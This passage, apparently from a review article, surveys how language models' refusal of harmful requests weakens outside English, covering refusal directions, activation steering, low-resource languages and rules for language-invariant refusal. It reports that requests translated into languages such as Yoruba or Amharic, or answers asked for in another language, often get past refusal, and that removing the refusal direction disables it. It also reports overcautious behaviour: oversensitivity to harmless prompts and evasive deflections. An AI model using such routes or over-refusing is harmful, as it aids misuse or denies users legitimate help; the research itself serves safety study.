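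The weak-signal explanation has the best support, but it leaves many failures in Qwen and Llama unexplained. In the languages with the least training text, the signal may be mostly missing. All of these studies translate the whole prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the instruction's language from the effect of the stated goal's language.

### Finding a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Researchers usually read the activation at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request.

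To find how harm shows up in these numbers, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. If μ_H and μ_N are the averages for harmful and harmless prompts at a given layer, the direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A prompt *x* with activation h(*x*) then gets the score

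s(*x*) = h(*x*) · v

which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. In an invented model with only two numbers per activation, suppose harmful prompts average (5, 1) and harmless ones average (1, −2). The difference is (4, 3) and its length is 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is close to the harmful average of 4.6 and far from the harmless average of −0.4.

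Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) to find a direction that affects refusal in English. Removing it from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. To add it, researchers replace the activation h with h + λv while the model runs, where v is the direction and λ sets the strength.

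Some papers use the term "harmfulness direction" and others "refusal direction", even for directions calculated in the same way. In stricter usage, a harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and a refusal direction is one whose strength affects whether the model refuses, though one direction can meet both definitions.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) that refusal also involves more than one direction. A single direction may still be a reasonable simplification for comparing languages. When Ifebi and colleagues fitted five refusal directions in each of three small models, only the main one carried over well from English to other languages.

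### Do harmful and harmless requests look alike outside English?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the case for poor separation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate and found that the refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Adding a direction computed in English, German or Thai restored refusal in most of the other languages. The English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Removing a direction computed in one language also weakened refusal in the others.

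If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct groups in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is its average distance from its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group, and the score is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

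A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table shows the average score and, after the slash, the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 / 1.9 | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.31 / 0.4 |
| German | 0.22 / 3.5 | 0.24 / 13.5 | 0.29 / 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.20 / 14.9 | 0.28 / 3.1 |
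| Thai | 0.24 / 10.0 | 0.21 / 21.0 | 0.28 / 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 / 82.9 | 0.29 / 74.0 | 0.23 / 56.6 |

English has the best separation in every model, as the explanation predicts. Among the other languages, separation is a poor guide to refusal. In Llama, German has the lowest silhouette score, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful German requests, compared with 82.9% in Yoruba, which scores higher. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though they are close to the harmless ones. If that is right, the silhouette score doesn't measure what matters for refusal.

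They also noticed that the harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. This pattern would appear if the harmful and harmless groups overlapped, or if they were distinct but the harmful group had moved partway towards the harmless one.

### A signal too weak to trigger refusal

Poor separation and a weak signal can lead to the same refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5.5. The table gives invented scores for four harmful and four harmless requests in each of three languages.

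| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Harmful requests refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Weak signal | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Poor separation | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3.5, 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.63 |

The AUC is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With a weak signal, every score is three points lower than in English, but a threshold of 2 would make the model refuse all four harmful requests and no harmless ones. When the groups are mixed, no threshold separates them. At 2.5, for example, the model would refuse three of the harmful requests but also two of the harmless ones.

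Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested which picture fits real models. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

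| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, so the direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages where the models rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals there, but it had to be added more strongly than in high-resource languages. These results are consistent with a harm signal that is present but weak in low-resource languages.

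Aziz and colleagues did not measure whether the answers that weren't refusals gave usable help, so some of the drop in refusal rates could be capability failure. The AUC doesn't depend on the answers, but the harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and style as well as in harm. The harmful ones came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so a direction could partly be separating topics such as hacking and cooking.

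Ifebi and colleagues set a stricter test by writing a harmless version of each harmful prompt with the same sentence structure and length. Simple classifiers trained on the activations still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in 13 languages, including English, Hindi and Swahili. But in Yoruba and Zulu their performance fell towards chance in the late layers, and in Guaraní the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely at every layer. Poor separation therefore seems to be a real problem in the lowest-resource languages, while a weak signal better explains weaker refusal in languages with somewhat more text.

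Ifebi and colleagues' results also suggest why the signal might be weak. They compared the directions that represent harm in each language with the English ones. The angles were roughly 40° to 65° even for languages such as German and Spanish, and close to 90° for the lowest-resource group. If refusal responds mainly to harm along the English direction, a larger angle reduces the signal's effect. A signal of strength 10 contributes 10 × cos 60° = 5 at an angle of 60°, and less than 1 at 85°.

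### Shared detection and late refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured harm and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers. All but one of these layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token to only six. They used 100 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

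The middle of the model depended much less on language than either end. A simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from the activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The harm directions of the six languages were also very similar at layer 11. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

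Kompella and Mahajan compared activations from refusals with activations from answers that complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. Most of it appeared in the late layers, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

The experts follow a similar pattern. For each language and layer, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. At layer 11, the index between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing six experts (6 ÷ 14). By layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, no better than chance. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same rise and fall. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages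 and 7% in English.

Kompella and Mahajan's figures suggest that weaker detection of harm contributes to the gap between languages, although they conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so the English signal was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as strong.

The researchers also strengthened the signal by adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model wrote. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, and only 4% of the benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. This suggests that the late experts are not the main obstacle, because if they were, a stronger signal from the middle layers should not have helped this much. The evidence about experts is also only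 a correlation, because the researchers did not send Hindi prompts through the late experts that English uses to see whether refusal returned.

Timing also mattered, as the effect of adding the direction during a single pass through the model faded within about two layers. Refusal in Sarvam-30B seems to build up as the model writes, which may happen only in models that reason before answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B does not reason this way, so it could not be used to check this.

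Other teams have found smaller components that languages share. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified sets of neurons, under 0.3% of the total, that support refusal in both English and another language. Disabling these neurons weakened refusal in the other languages, while disabling the same number of random neurons made little difference. Models tended to be less safe in languages that shared fewer of these neurons with English. *Safety Kernel* (2026) also describes a compact set of safety neurons shared across languages, and *LASA* (2026) looks for the layer where activations depend most on meaning and least on language. All three papers use what they find as a target for further training.

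*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) broke activations down into individual features in eight languages, using the same Llama and Qwen models as Aziz and colleagues and the same version of Gemma. It looked for features that predicted whether an answer would be harmful and others that identified the prompt's language. Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the safety signals were strongest in the late layers. In the late layers, safety features pointed in similar directions to language features in Llama and Qwen, but much less so in Gemma. Changing the safety features could damage the language of the answer, and in one experiment it switched the answer to another language.

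This result supports the view that a model's middle layers are shared across languages and its last layers are more language-specific, at least for Llama and Qwen. It fits less well with Wang and colleagues' finding of parallel directions, since English was the most isolated of the eight languages. Both results can be true because Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the five strongest features in each layer, while a difference of means combines everything that separates the two groups.

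### What happens when the signal is stronger?

Repairs can test the weak-signal explanation against the late-refusal one. If a weak signal is the only problem, strengthening that signal should make the model refuse. Any failures that remain must have another cause.

Aziz and colleagues built a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the model's activations, using ten directions from the high-resource languages, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier marks a prompt as harmful, the method adds the harm direction while the model answers; otherwise it removes the direction, which helps avoid false refusals.

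They judged the results by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score zero. The table shows the average over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
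| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |

Overall, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and false refusal rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, rose from 34.0 to 54.5. The best rival method, given the same examples, reached 33.6, no better than the unmodified models. A classifier trained only on high-resource languages made Llama worse, which shows why calibration matters.

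The repair also worked on prompts in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages, which native speakers had written or edited for Indonesia. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama and from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma. The main result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of Google's translations. The method requires access to activations, so only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

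The next table groups all harmful requests in the low-resource languages by their outcome after the repair. The remaining 0.8% to 6.3% are requests that the classifier missed but the model refused anyway.

| Model | Detected and refused | Detected but not refused | Missed and not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 8.6% |

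After the researchers strengthened the signal, Gemma failed to refuse fewer than 1% of the harmful requests that the classifier detected, compared with about 30% for Qwen and 39% for Llama. The extreme case was Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier detected 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests with the strengthened signal.

A weak signal therefore explains most of the failures in Gemma but leaves a large share of those in Qwen and Llama unexplained. Those are also the two models in which Upadhyaya and Sikdar found late safety features entangled with language, as the late-refusal explanation would predict, but three models are too few to establish a link. The added signal may also have still been too small for some languages, because Aziz and colleagues set its strength from the high-resource scores and did not tune it for each language.

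Kompella and Mahajan tried to restore refusal by changing the late layers of Sarvam-30B, where some experts push towards refusal and an attention component in the last layer pushes against it. Halving the strength of that component restored refusal for 54% of the harmful requests the model had previously complied with. The modified model refused only 1 of 35 benign requests, but became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the experts worked badly and damaged the model's fluency. This shows that changing the late layers can restore refusal, but not that those layers caused the gap between languages.

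### Languages with very little training text

Wang and colleagues' method worked least well in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in their study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score | Compliance after adding the English direction |
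|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Separation predicts refusal well in these languages, unlike in the earlier study. The model complied most in Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages where harmful and harmless prompts were hardest to tell apart. Adding the English direction still cut compliance by more than half in both, so the model was able to refuse in those languages. Ivanova reports this result only for harmful requests, and adding the direction to every prompt would probably also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

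She also found that transfer is asymmetric. The English and Belarusian directions affected refusal in the other languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions mostly did not. To measure this, she removed each direction and calculated

Δ = (c_after − c_before) ÷ (1 − c_before)

where c is the compliance rate. This is the share of remaining refusals that disappears, and it is a fairer measure than the raw change when a model already complies with nearly everything. For example, a rise from 92% to 96% is only four points, but it means that half of the remaining refusals have gone, so Δ is 0.5.

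Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to affect refusal reliably in any language. Δ was close to zero or negative in Bashkir and Tajik themselves, but her compliance rates imply that the Tajik direction had a Δ of about 0.63 in Belarusian and 0.30 in English. The asymmetry is real but less complete than her summary suggests. It may come partly from the method, which Wang and colleagues designed to use only harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. There are presumably few of those in Tajik, and averaging over a few prompts gives a noisy direction.

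At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two were more similar at layers 35 to 40, and for Tajik the best match was at layers 20 to 25. When a study reads only one layer, a signal that seems to be missing may therefore be in a different layer.

This is a concern for Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, who report their main results for layer 16. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. If r_en is the difference between the average unsafe and safe activations in English, and r_L is the same difference in another language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

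(r_en · r_L) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The share was negative in several cases, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on the English direction.

A small positive share is compatible with the weak but readable signal that Aziz and colleagues found, but a negative share is not. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a share of −7.4%, while Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless Amharic prompts well above chance. This conflict could be due to the studies' different prompts, layers or baselines (English or high-resource languages). Amharic is also a difficult case because the models break its script into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before harm detection begins.

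Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the harmful prompts to suit local culture. The rewritten prompts and the literal translations differed from safe prompts in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996). Local wording was therefore not the main reason for the weak signal. But their measurements are correlational, because they did not add or remove anything to see whether refusal changed.

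### Prompts that mix languages

No published study appears to have measured the harm signal in prompts whose instruction and stated goal are in different languages. Ifebi and colleagues came closest, but they present activation results for their fully translated prompts, not for those with only the harmful words translated.

The three explanations imply different results for an experiment like Zhou and colleagues', in which translating the goal into Spanish lowered refusal in three models and translating the instruction had little effect. If the signal is weak, harmful prompts should score lower in the middle layers when the goal is in Spanish, but about the same as in English when only the instruction is in Spanish. If separation is poor, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts should start to overlap when the goal is translated. If the problem arises later, the scores should stay the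 same while refusals fall.

That experiment would need to pair every prompt with a harmless version and fix the response language, since a model about to answer in Spanish may use different late layers. It should also cover several layers, because a drop at one could mean only that the signal has moved to another.

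## Which differences of language should refusal ignore?

In most experiments so far, any change in refusal between languages counts as a fault. That is plainly right for a weapon recipe, which is as dangerous in Igbo as in English. It is less clear for a word that is an insult in one language and harmless in another. The strongest case is for ignoring the language the user writes in. The language of the content or the answer can matter, because it can change what a text means or whom it harms.

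### Four candidate rules

Let r(m, k, i, c, a) be the probability that a model refuses a request, where m is the request's meaning and k is its context, such as who is asking and why. The variables i, c and a are the languages of the instruction, content and answer, and each can be a mixture of languages. "Content" is the stated goal, the supplied text or the recalled content, depending on the request. A prime (′) marks a changed language.

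| Rule | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Request-language invariance | r(m, k, i, c, a) = r(m, k, i′, c, a) |
| Content-language invariance | r(m, k, i, c, a) = r(m, k, i, c′, a) |
| Full invariance | r(m, k, i, c, a) = r(m, k, i′, c′, a′) |
| Conditional invariance | the same as full invariance, but only when h(m, k, i, c, a) = h(m, k, i′, c′, a′) |

The function h is the harm likely to follow if the model helps. In a plain request, the user writes both the goal and the instruction, so request-language invariance means that r stays the same when the language of both changes together: r(m, k, i, i, a) = r(m, k, i′, i′, a).

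A model could satisfy request-language invariance by refusing a harmful request in both English and Spanish, yet still help when only the goal is in Spanish. Content-language invariance rules this out. Neither rule covers the language of the answer, so a user might still get past a refusal by asking for the answer in Chinese. The answer's language mattered in Nawal and colleagues' agent tests. Only full invariance covers every combination of request, content and answer language.

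All four rules apply only when a change of language leaves the meaning the same. The only disagreement between full and conditional invariance is therefore whether two requests with the same meaning can differ in the harm they are likely to do.

Researchers test invariance with translations, so they have to assume that the translations preserve the meaning. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption when they built *LinguaSafe*, a safety test with 45,000 entries in 12 languages. In samples of the entries they adapted from English, plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After automatic refinement and human review, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Some apparent violations of invariance are therefore probably translation errors.

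### Why equal treatment is not enough

A model that refuses everything has r = 1 for every request. Both sides of each equation are 1, so the model satisfies request-language, content-language and full invariance. It also satisfies conditional invariance, because that rule only forbids differences. A model that never refuses satisfies all four for the same reason.

Any of these rules therefore needs a companion requirement about how good the decisions are. For every combination of languages ℓ = (i, c, a), it could set two limits:

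U(ℓ) ≤ δ and H(ℓ) ≥ η

U is the rate of unsafe compliance with harmful requests, and H is the share of acceptable requests that get a usable answer. H is a better measure here than the false refusal rate, because a model that answered every Igbo request with nonsense would have no false refusals.

Ning and colleagues' results show why both limits matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a vulnerability score of 13.95 in English, 6.97 in Arabic and 5.93 in Thai, where a lower score means a safer model. But it was also highly oversensitive in Arabic and Thai, treating harmless prompts as risky. The model was more cautious in those languages, but not necessarily better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

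### The case for ignoring every difference

People who want harmful help can choose which language to use. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 harmful English prompts and on human-corrected translations into seven African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help with 2% of the prompts in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. Its low rate in English therefore offers little protection against someone with a translation tool.

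Most people who write in Yoruba aren't attacking anything, and they too have a claim to equal treatment. In the study by Akinode and colleagues, refusal averaged 78% in English and 63% in the African languages, across 16 models and all the harmful prompts. Harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%, while what the study calls deflection, a response that neither helps nor refuses, rose from 6% to 20%. For ordinary speakers, the larger loss may be that the model often fails to address what they wrote.

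A moderation system can flag too much harmless text and miss too much hateful text in the same language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran hate-speech tests in 11 languages on five open moderation systems, which flag harmful text. One system, PolyGuard, flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic texts that resembled hate speech, a higher share than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of hateful Arabic statements that contained no slurs or explicit insults. It missed at most 5.7% of such statements in every other language except Hindi, which was written in the Latin alphabet for the test. Making PolyGuard less sensitive so that it flagged fewer harmless Arabic texts would have made it miss more hateful ones.

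PolyGuard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, so this test was outside its intended use. Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that sells systems for recognising harmful behaviour. They favour this approach in their paper, although they did not test the company's products.

Full invariance is also easy to audit. If a model refuses a weapon request in English but answers it in Hausa, auditors don't have to decide whether a cultural difference justified the answer. A rule with exceptions makes it easier for developers to explain away failures.

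### The case for exceptions

Sometimes a model needs to know the language to know what a word means. "Negro" is the ordinary Spanish word for the colour black, but in English it is a dated and often offensive word for a Black person, so a model would be wrong to react to it the same way in both languages. This is consistent with the rules, because the word's meaning differs between the languages. But the rules should not be tested mechanically, since a slur with no equivalent in another language has no true translation to compare it with.

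Another argument is that translated tests miss local harms. Native speakers adapted TukaBench's translated prompts to African settings. Writers in Nigeria also composed 343 new prompts, which translators adapted for each language. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which models gave harmful help, first in English and then on average in the seven African languages.

| Model | Translated prompts | Adapted prompts | Locally written prompts |
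|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 / 3 | 7 / 11 | 9 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 / 4 | 11 / 8 | 20 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 / 8 | 8 / 11 | 19 / 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 / 32 | 17 / 38 | 23 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 / 19 | 12 / 20 | 22 / 20 |

Local content made all five models less safe even in English. DeepSeek's 19-point gap between English and the African languages disappeared on the locally written prompts, but only because its English results became as bad as its results in those languages. A test using only translated prompts would have missed much of this risk.

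The three sets of prompts are not equally harmful, though. One original prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. Its adapted version asks what tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan exams, which a journalist might reasonably want to know. The researchers deliberately made the locally written set harder by dropping prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The automatic grading is also not very reliable. On a sample of answers in six of the African languages, GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority label from human annotators only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili.

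Even if the results are right, they justify better tests, not letting refusal vary with language. A question about Ugandan exams should get the same decision in English as in Swahili. The same applies to a case in *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people in Ghana, Nigeria and India helped find failures in image generators. Some Nigerian participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because cats are locally associated with witchcraft. The prompt was in Pidgin, but a Nigerian writing in standard English could make the same association. The place matters here, and the prompt's language is only a rough guide to it.

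A better argument for exceptions is that the language of a message can indicate its intended victims. If someone asks for an angry speech about an ethnic group's supposed betrayal, the speech is more dangerous in a language spoken where that group is already under attack. The response language is evidence of who will read the speech and what they might do. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

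But a model that treats the language of a request as evidence can easily become suspicious of everyone who speaks it. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. A model that became more suspicious of requests in Amharic would also fail journalists, aid workers and people trying to report threats.

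One way to limit this problem is to treat the request language and the response language differently. The request language is mostly evidence about the user, so it should not count against them. The response language can indicate who will read a text, so it could count when the user plans to publish or send the text. This exception would be narrow, because in an ordinary chat the two languages are usually the same and only the user reads the answer.

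It could also be hard to build. In the unlearning experiments, trying to make a model forget facts in only one language usually damaged its knowledge in the others too.

### When the model barely understands

A model that only half understands a request can't tell whether it is harmful. It might seem safest to refuse, but admitting the difficulty is usually better. Suppose that p is the chance that the request is harmful. B is the cost to a harmless user of a refusal, and b is the cost of being told that the model had trouble with the language and that the user could rephrase. The expected costs are

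refusing: (1 − p)B

admitting difficulty: (1 − p)b

Neither response gives harmful help, so the harm term is zero for both. If b is smaller than B, admitting difficulty is better for any p below 1. A user with harmful intent can also rephrase, but then the model has a clearer request to judge.

The argument is weaker for people who speak no other language the model handles well, because for them b is close to B. It also assumes that the model takes no action before it reports the problem, but Nawal and colleagues' small models fetched web pages even for Igbo requests they didn't understand.

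The admission must also be true. Deflections in TukaBench often look like misunderstandings, but Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, most of which it must have understood. It deflected 44.0% of the prompts in the African languages, and some of those responses may have been unstated refusals too. A user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether to rephrase the request or give up.

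A model's failure to understand a request is not a lasting safeguard either. On locally written Amharic prompts, deflections fell from 50.2% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that some deflections became harmful answers because the newer model understood the prompts better.

### What developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, comes close to a rule on this subject. It ranks its principles by authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that a model can set aside when the context suggests it. For its own consumer products, OpenAI commits never to let localisation override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Under that policy, ChatGPT could adopt a different tone in Japan but could not relax a rule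 against helping with weapons.

This is close to language invariance but not the same, because localisation adapts a product to a place, and a Japanese speaker may live in Brazil. It is also a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models do not yet fully follow it.

OpenAI has since replaced that version with one organised around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Under the new Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms and consider context carefully. The firm boundaries fit full invariance, but the attention to consequences and norms is closer to the conditional rule. Mowshowitz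 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on localisation seems unlikely.

An earlier update supports admitting difficulty. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. But they say rules work better in some situations, such as when errors would have severe consequences or when a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Making a request in a model's weakest language is one way to exploit that lack, so their reasoning supports strict invariance for the gravest harms. They also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", which supports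 the companion requirement.

*Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* describes an example from the constitution in which a company has told Claude to speak only in formal English and a user wants French. The commentary argues that a company that wants English whatever the user speaks should say so explicitly. The example concerns the language of the response, not refusal, and which language Claude should use depends on why the company gave the instruction.

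### Four requests under the rules

Full invariance gives the right answer for a weapon recipe. If a model should refuse the request in English, it should also refuse it in Yoruba, in a mixture of the two, and when the user asks for the answer in Chinese. Conditional invariance leads to the same result because the likely harm is the same. With a translation tool, as many people can use a recipe in a language with few speakers as one in English.

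Suppose a user wants a slogan containing "queer", a slur that some people use as an insult and others use proudly about themselves. The decision should depend on how the slogan uses the word. Current systems are poor at judging this. Sabadin and colleagues report that four models in an earlier English test correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. If the slogan's translation uses a neutral word, the meaning has changed, so the decision need not be the same. If the other language has a word with the same history, the decision should not change with the language.

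Suppose a court interpreter supplies a hateful post in French and asks in English for a German translation. The task is acceptable, so the companion requirement means the model should help with every pair of languages it can handle. Full invariance alone would allow it to refuse for every pair. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives quoted text no authority by default, so the model should treat a threat or command in the post only as text to translate. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version allowed models to transform sensitive text that a user supplied, with separate rules for hateful content.

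The same translation could do harm outside a court. A user who wants the post in the language of the people it attacks may plan to send it to them. Conditional invariance would let the model consider the requested language, while full invariance would require it to judge the user's purpose from other evidence. Under either rule, anyone could still claim to work for a court.

**Song lyrics.** If someone asks in Chinese for the lyrics of a Korean song, request-language invariance requires the same decision as if they had asked in Korean. GPT-3.5-Turbo broke this rule when it refused far more often in French than in other languages. Content-language invariance is hard to apply because a song in another language is a different work. Asking for the lyrics in translation is also a different request, since it produces a different text. The decision should depend on whether the work is protected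 and whether the user has permission to copy or translate it, both of which belong to the context k. The law can differ between countries, but which law applies depends on where the copying happens, not on the language of the question.

### Average and worst-language standards

Even with a rule agreed, a developer has to decide how to combine results from many languages. An average standard weights the rate of unsafe compliance in each language by that language's share of use, w(ℓ). A worst-language standard considers only the highest rate:

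average: Σ w(ℓ) U(ℓ) ≤ δ

worst language: max U(ℓ) ≤ δ

If 99% of the harmful requests Claude Haiku 4.5 received were in English and 1% in Yoruba, its average on TukaBench's translated prompts would be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 58%, or about 2.6%. Its figure for the worst language would be 58%.

The average is useful for estimating the total harm a model does if people keep using their usual languages. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers can switch to the weakest language. A Yoruba speaker can also learn almost nothing from it about the service they get. For helpfulness, the equivalent standard is the lowest value of H, since a good answer in one language doesn't make up for a poor answer to someone who speaks another.

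Better models can raise average performance while barely improving in the languages they handle worst. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well moderation systems ranked hateful statements above similar but harmless ones. Across nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for a larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

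Guessing which language will be worst is risky. In Ning and colleagues' tests, both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had their worst vulnerability scores in Hungarian, which the researchers class as medium-resource, not in Bengali or Malay. Some of the prompts came from different sources in each language, so the Hungarian prompts may have been harder. Still, a developer who tested only English and a few low-resource languages would have missed this result.

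Sabadin and colleagues want evaluators to report the gap between the best and worst languages as a headline result. A gap can mislead if it covers only one kind of error. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in romanised Hindi (19.9%) than in any other language, but it also missed 77.1% of the hateful ones. Developers can also close a gap by making results in the best language worse, as happened by accident with DeepSeek on local prompts. Setting limits on U and H in every language avoids both problems.

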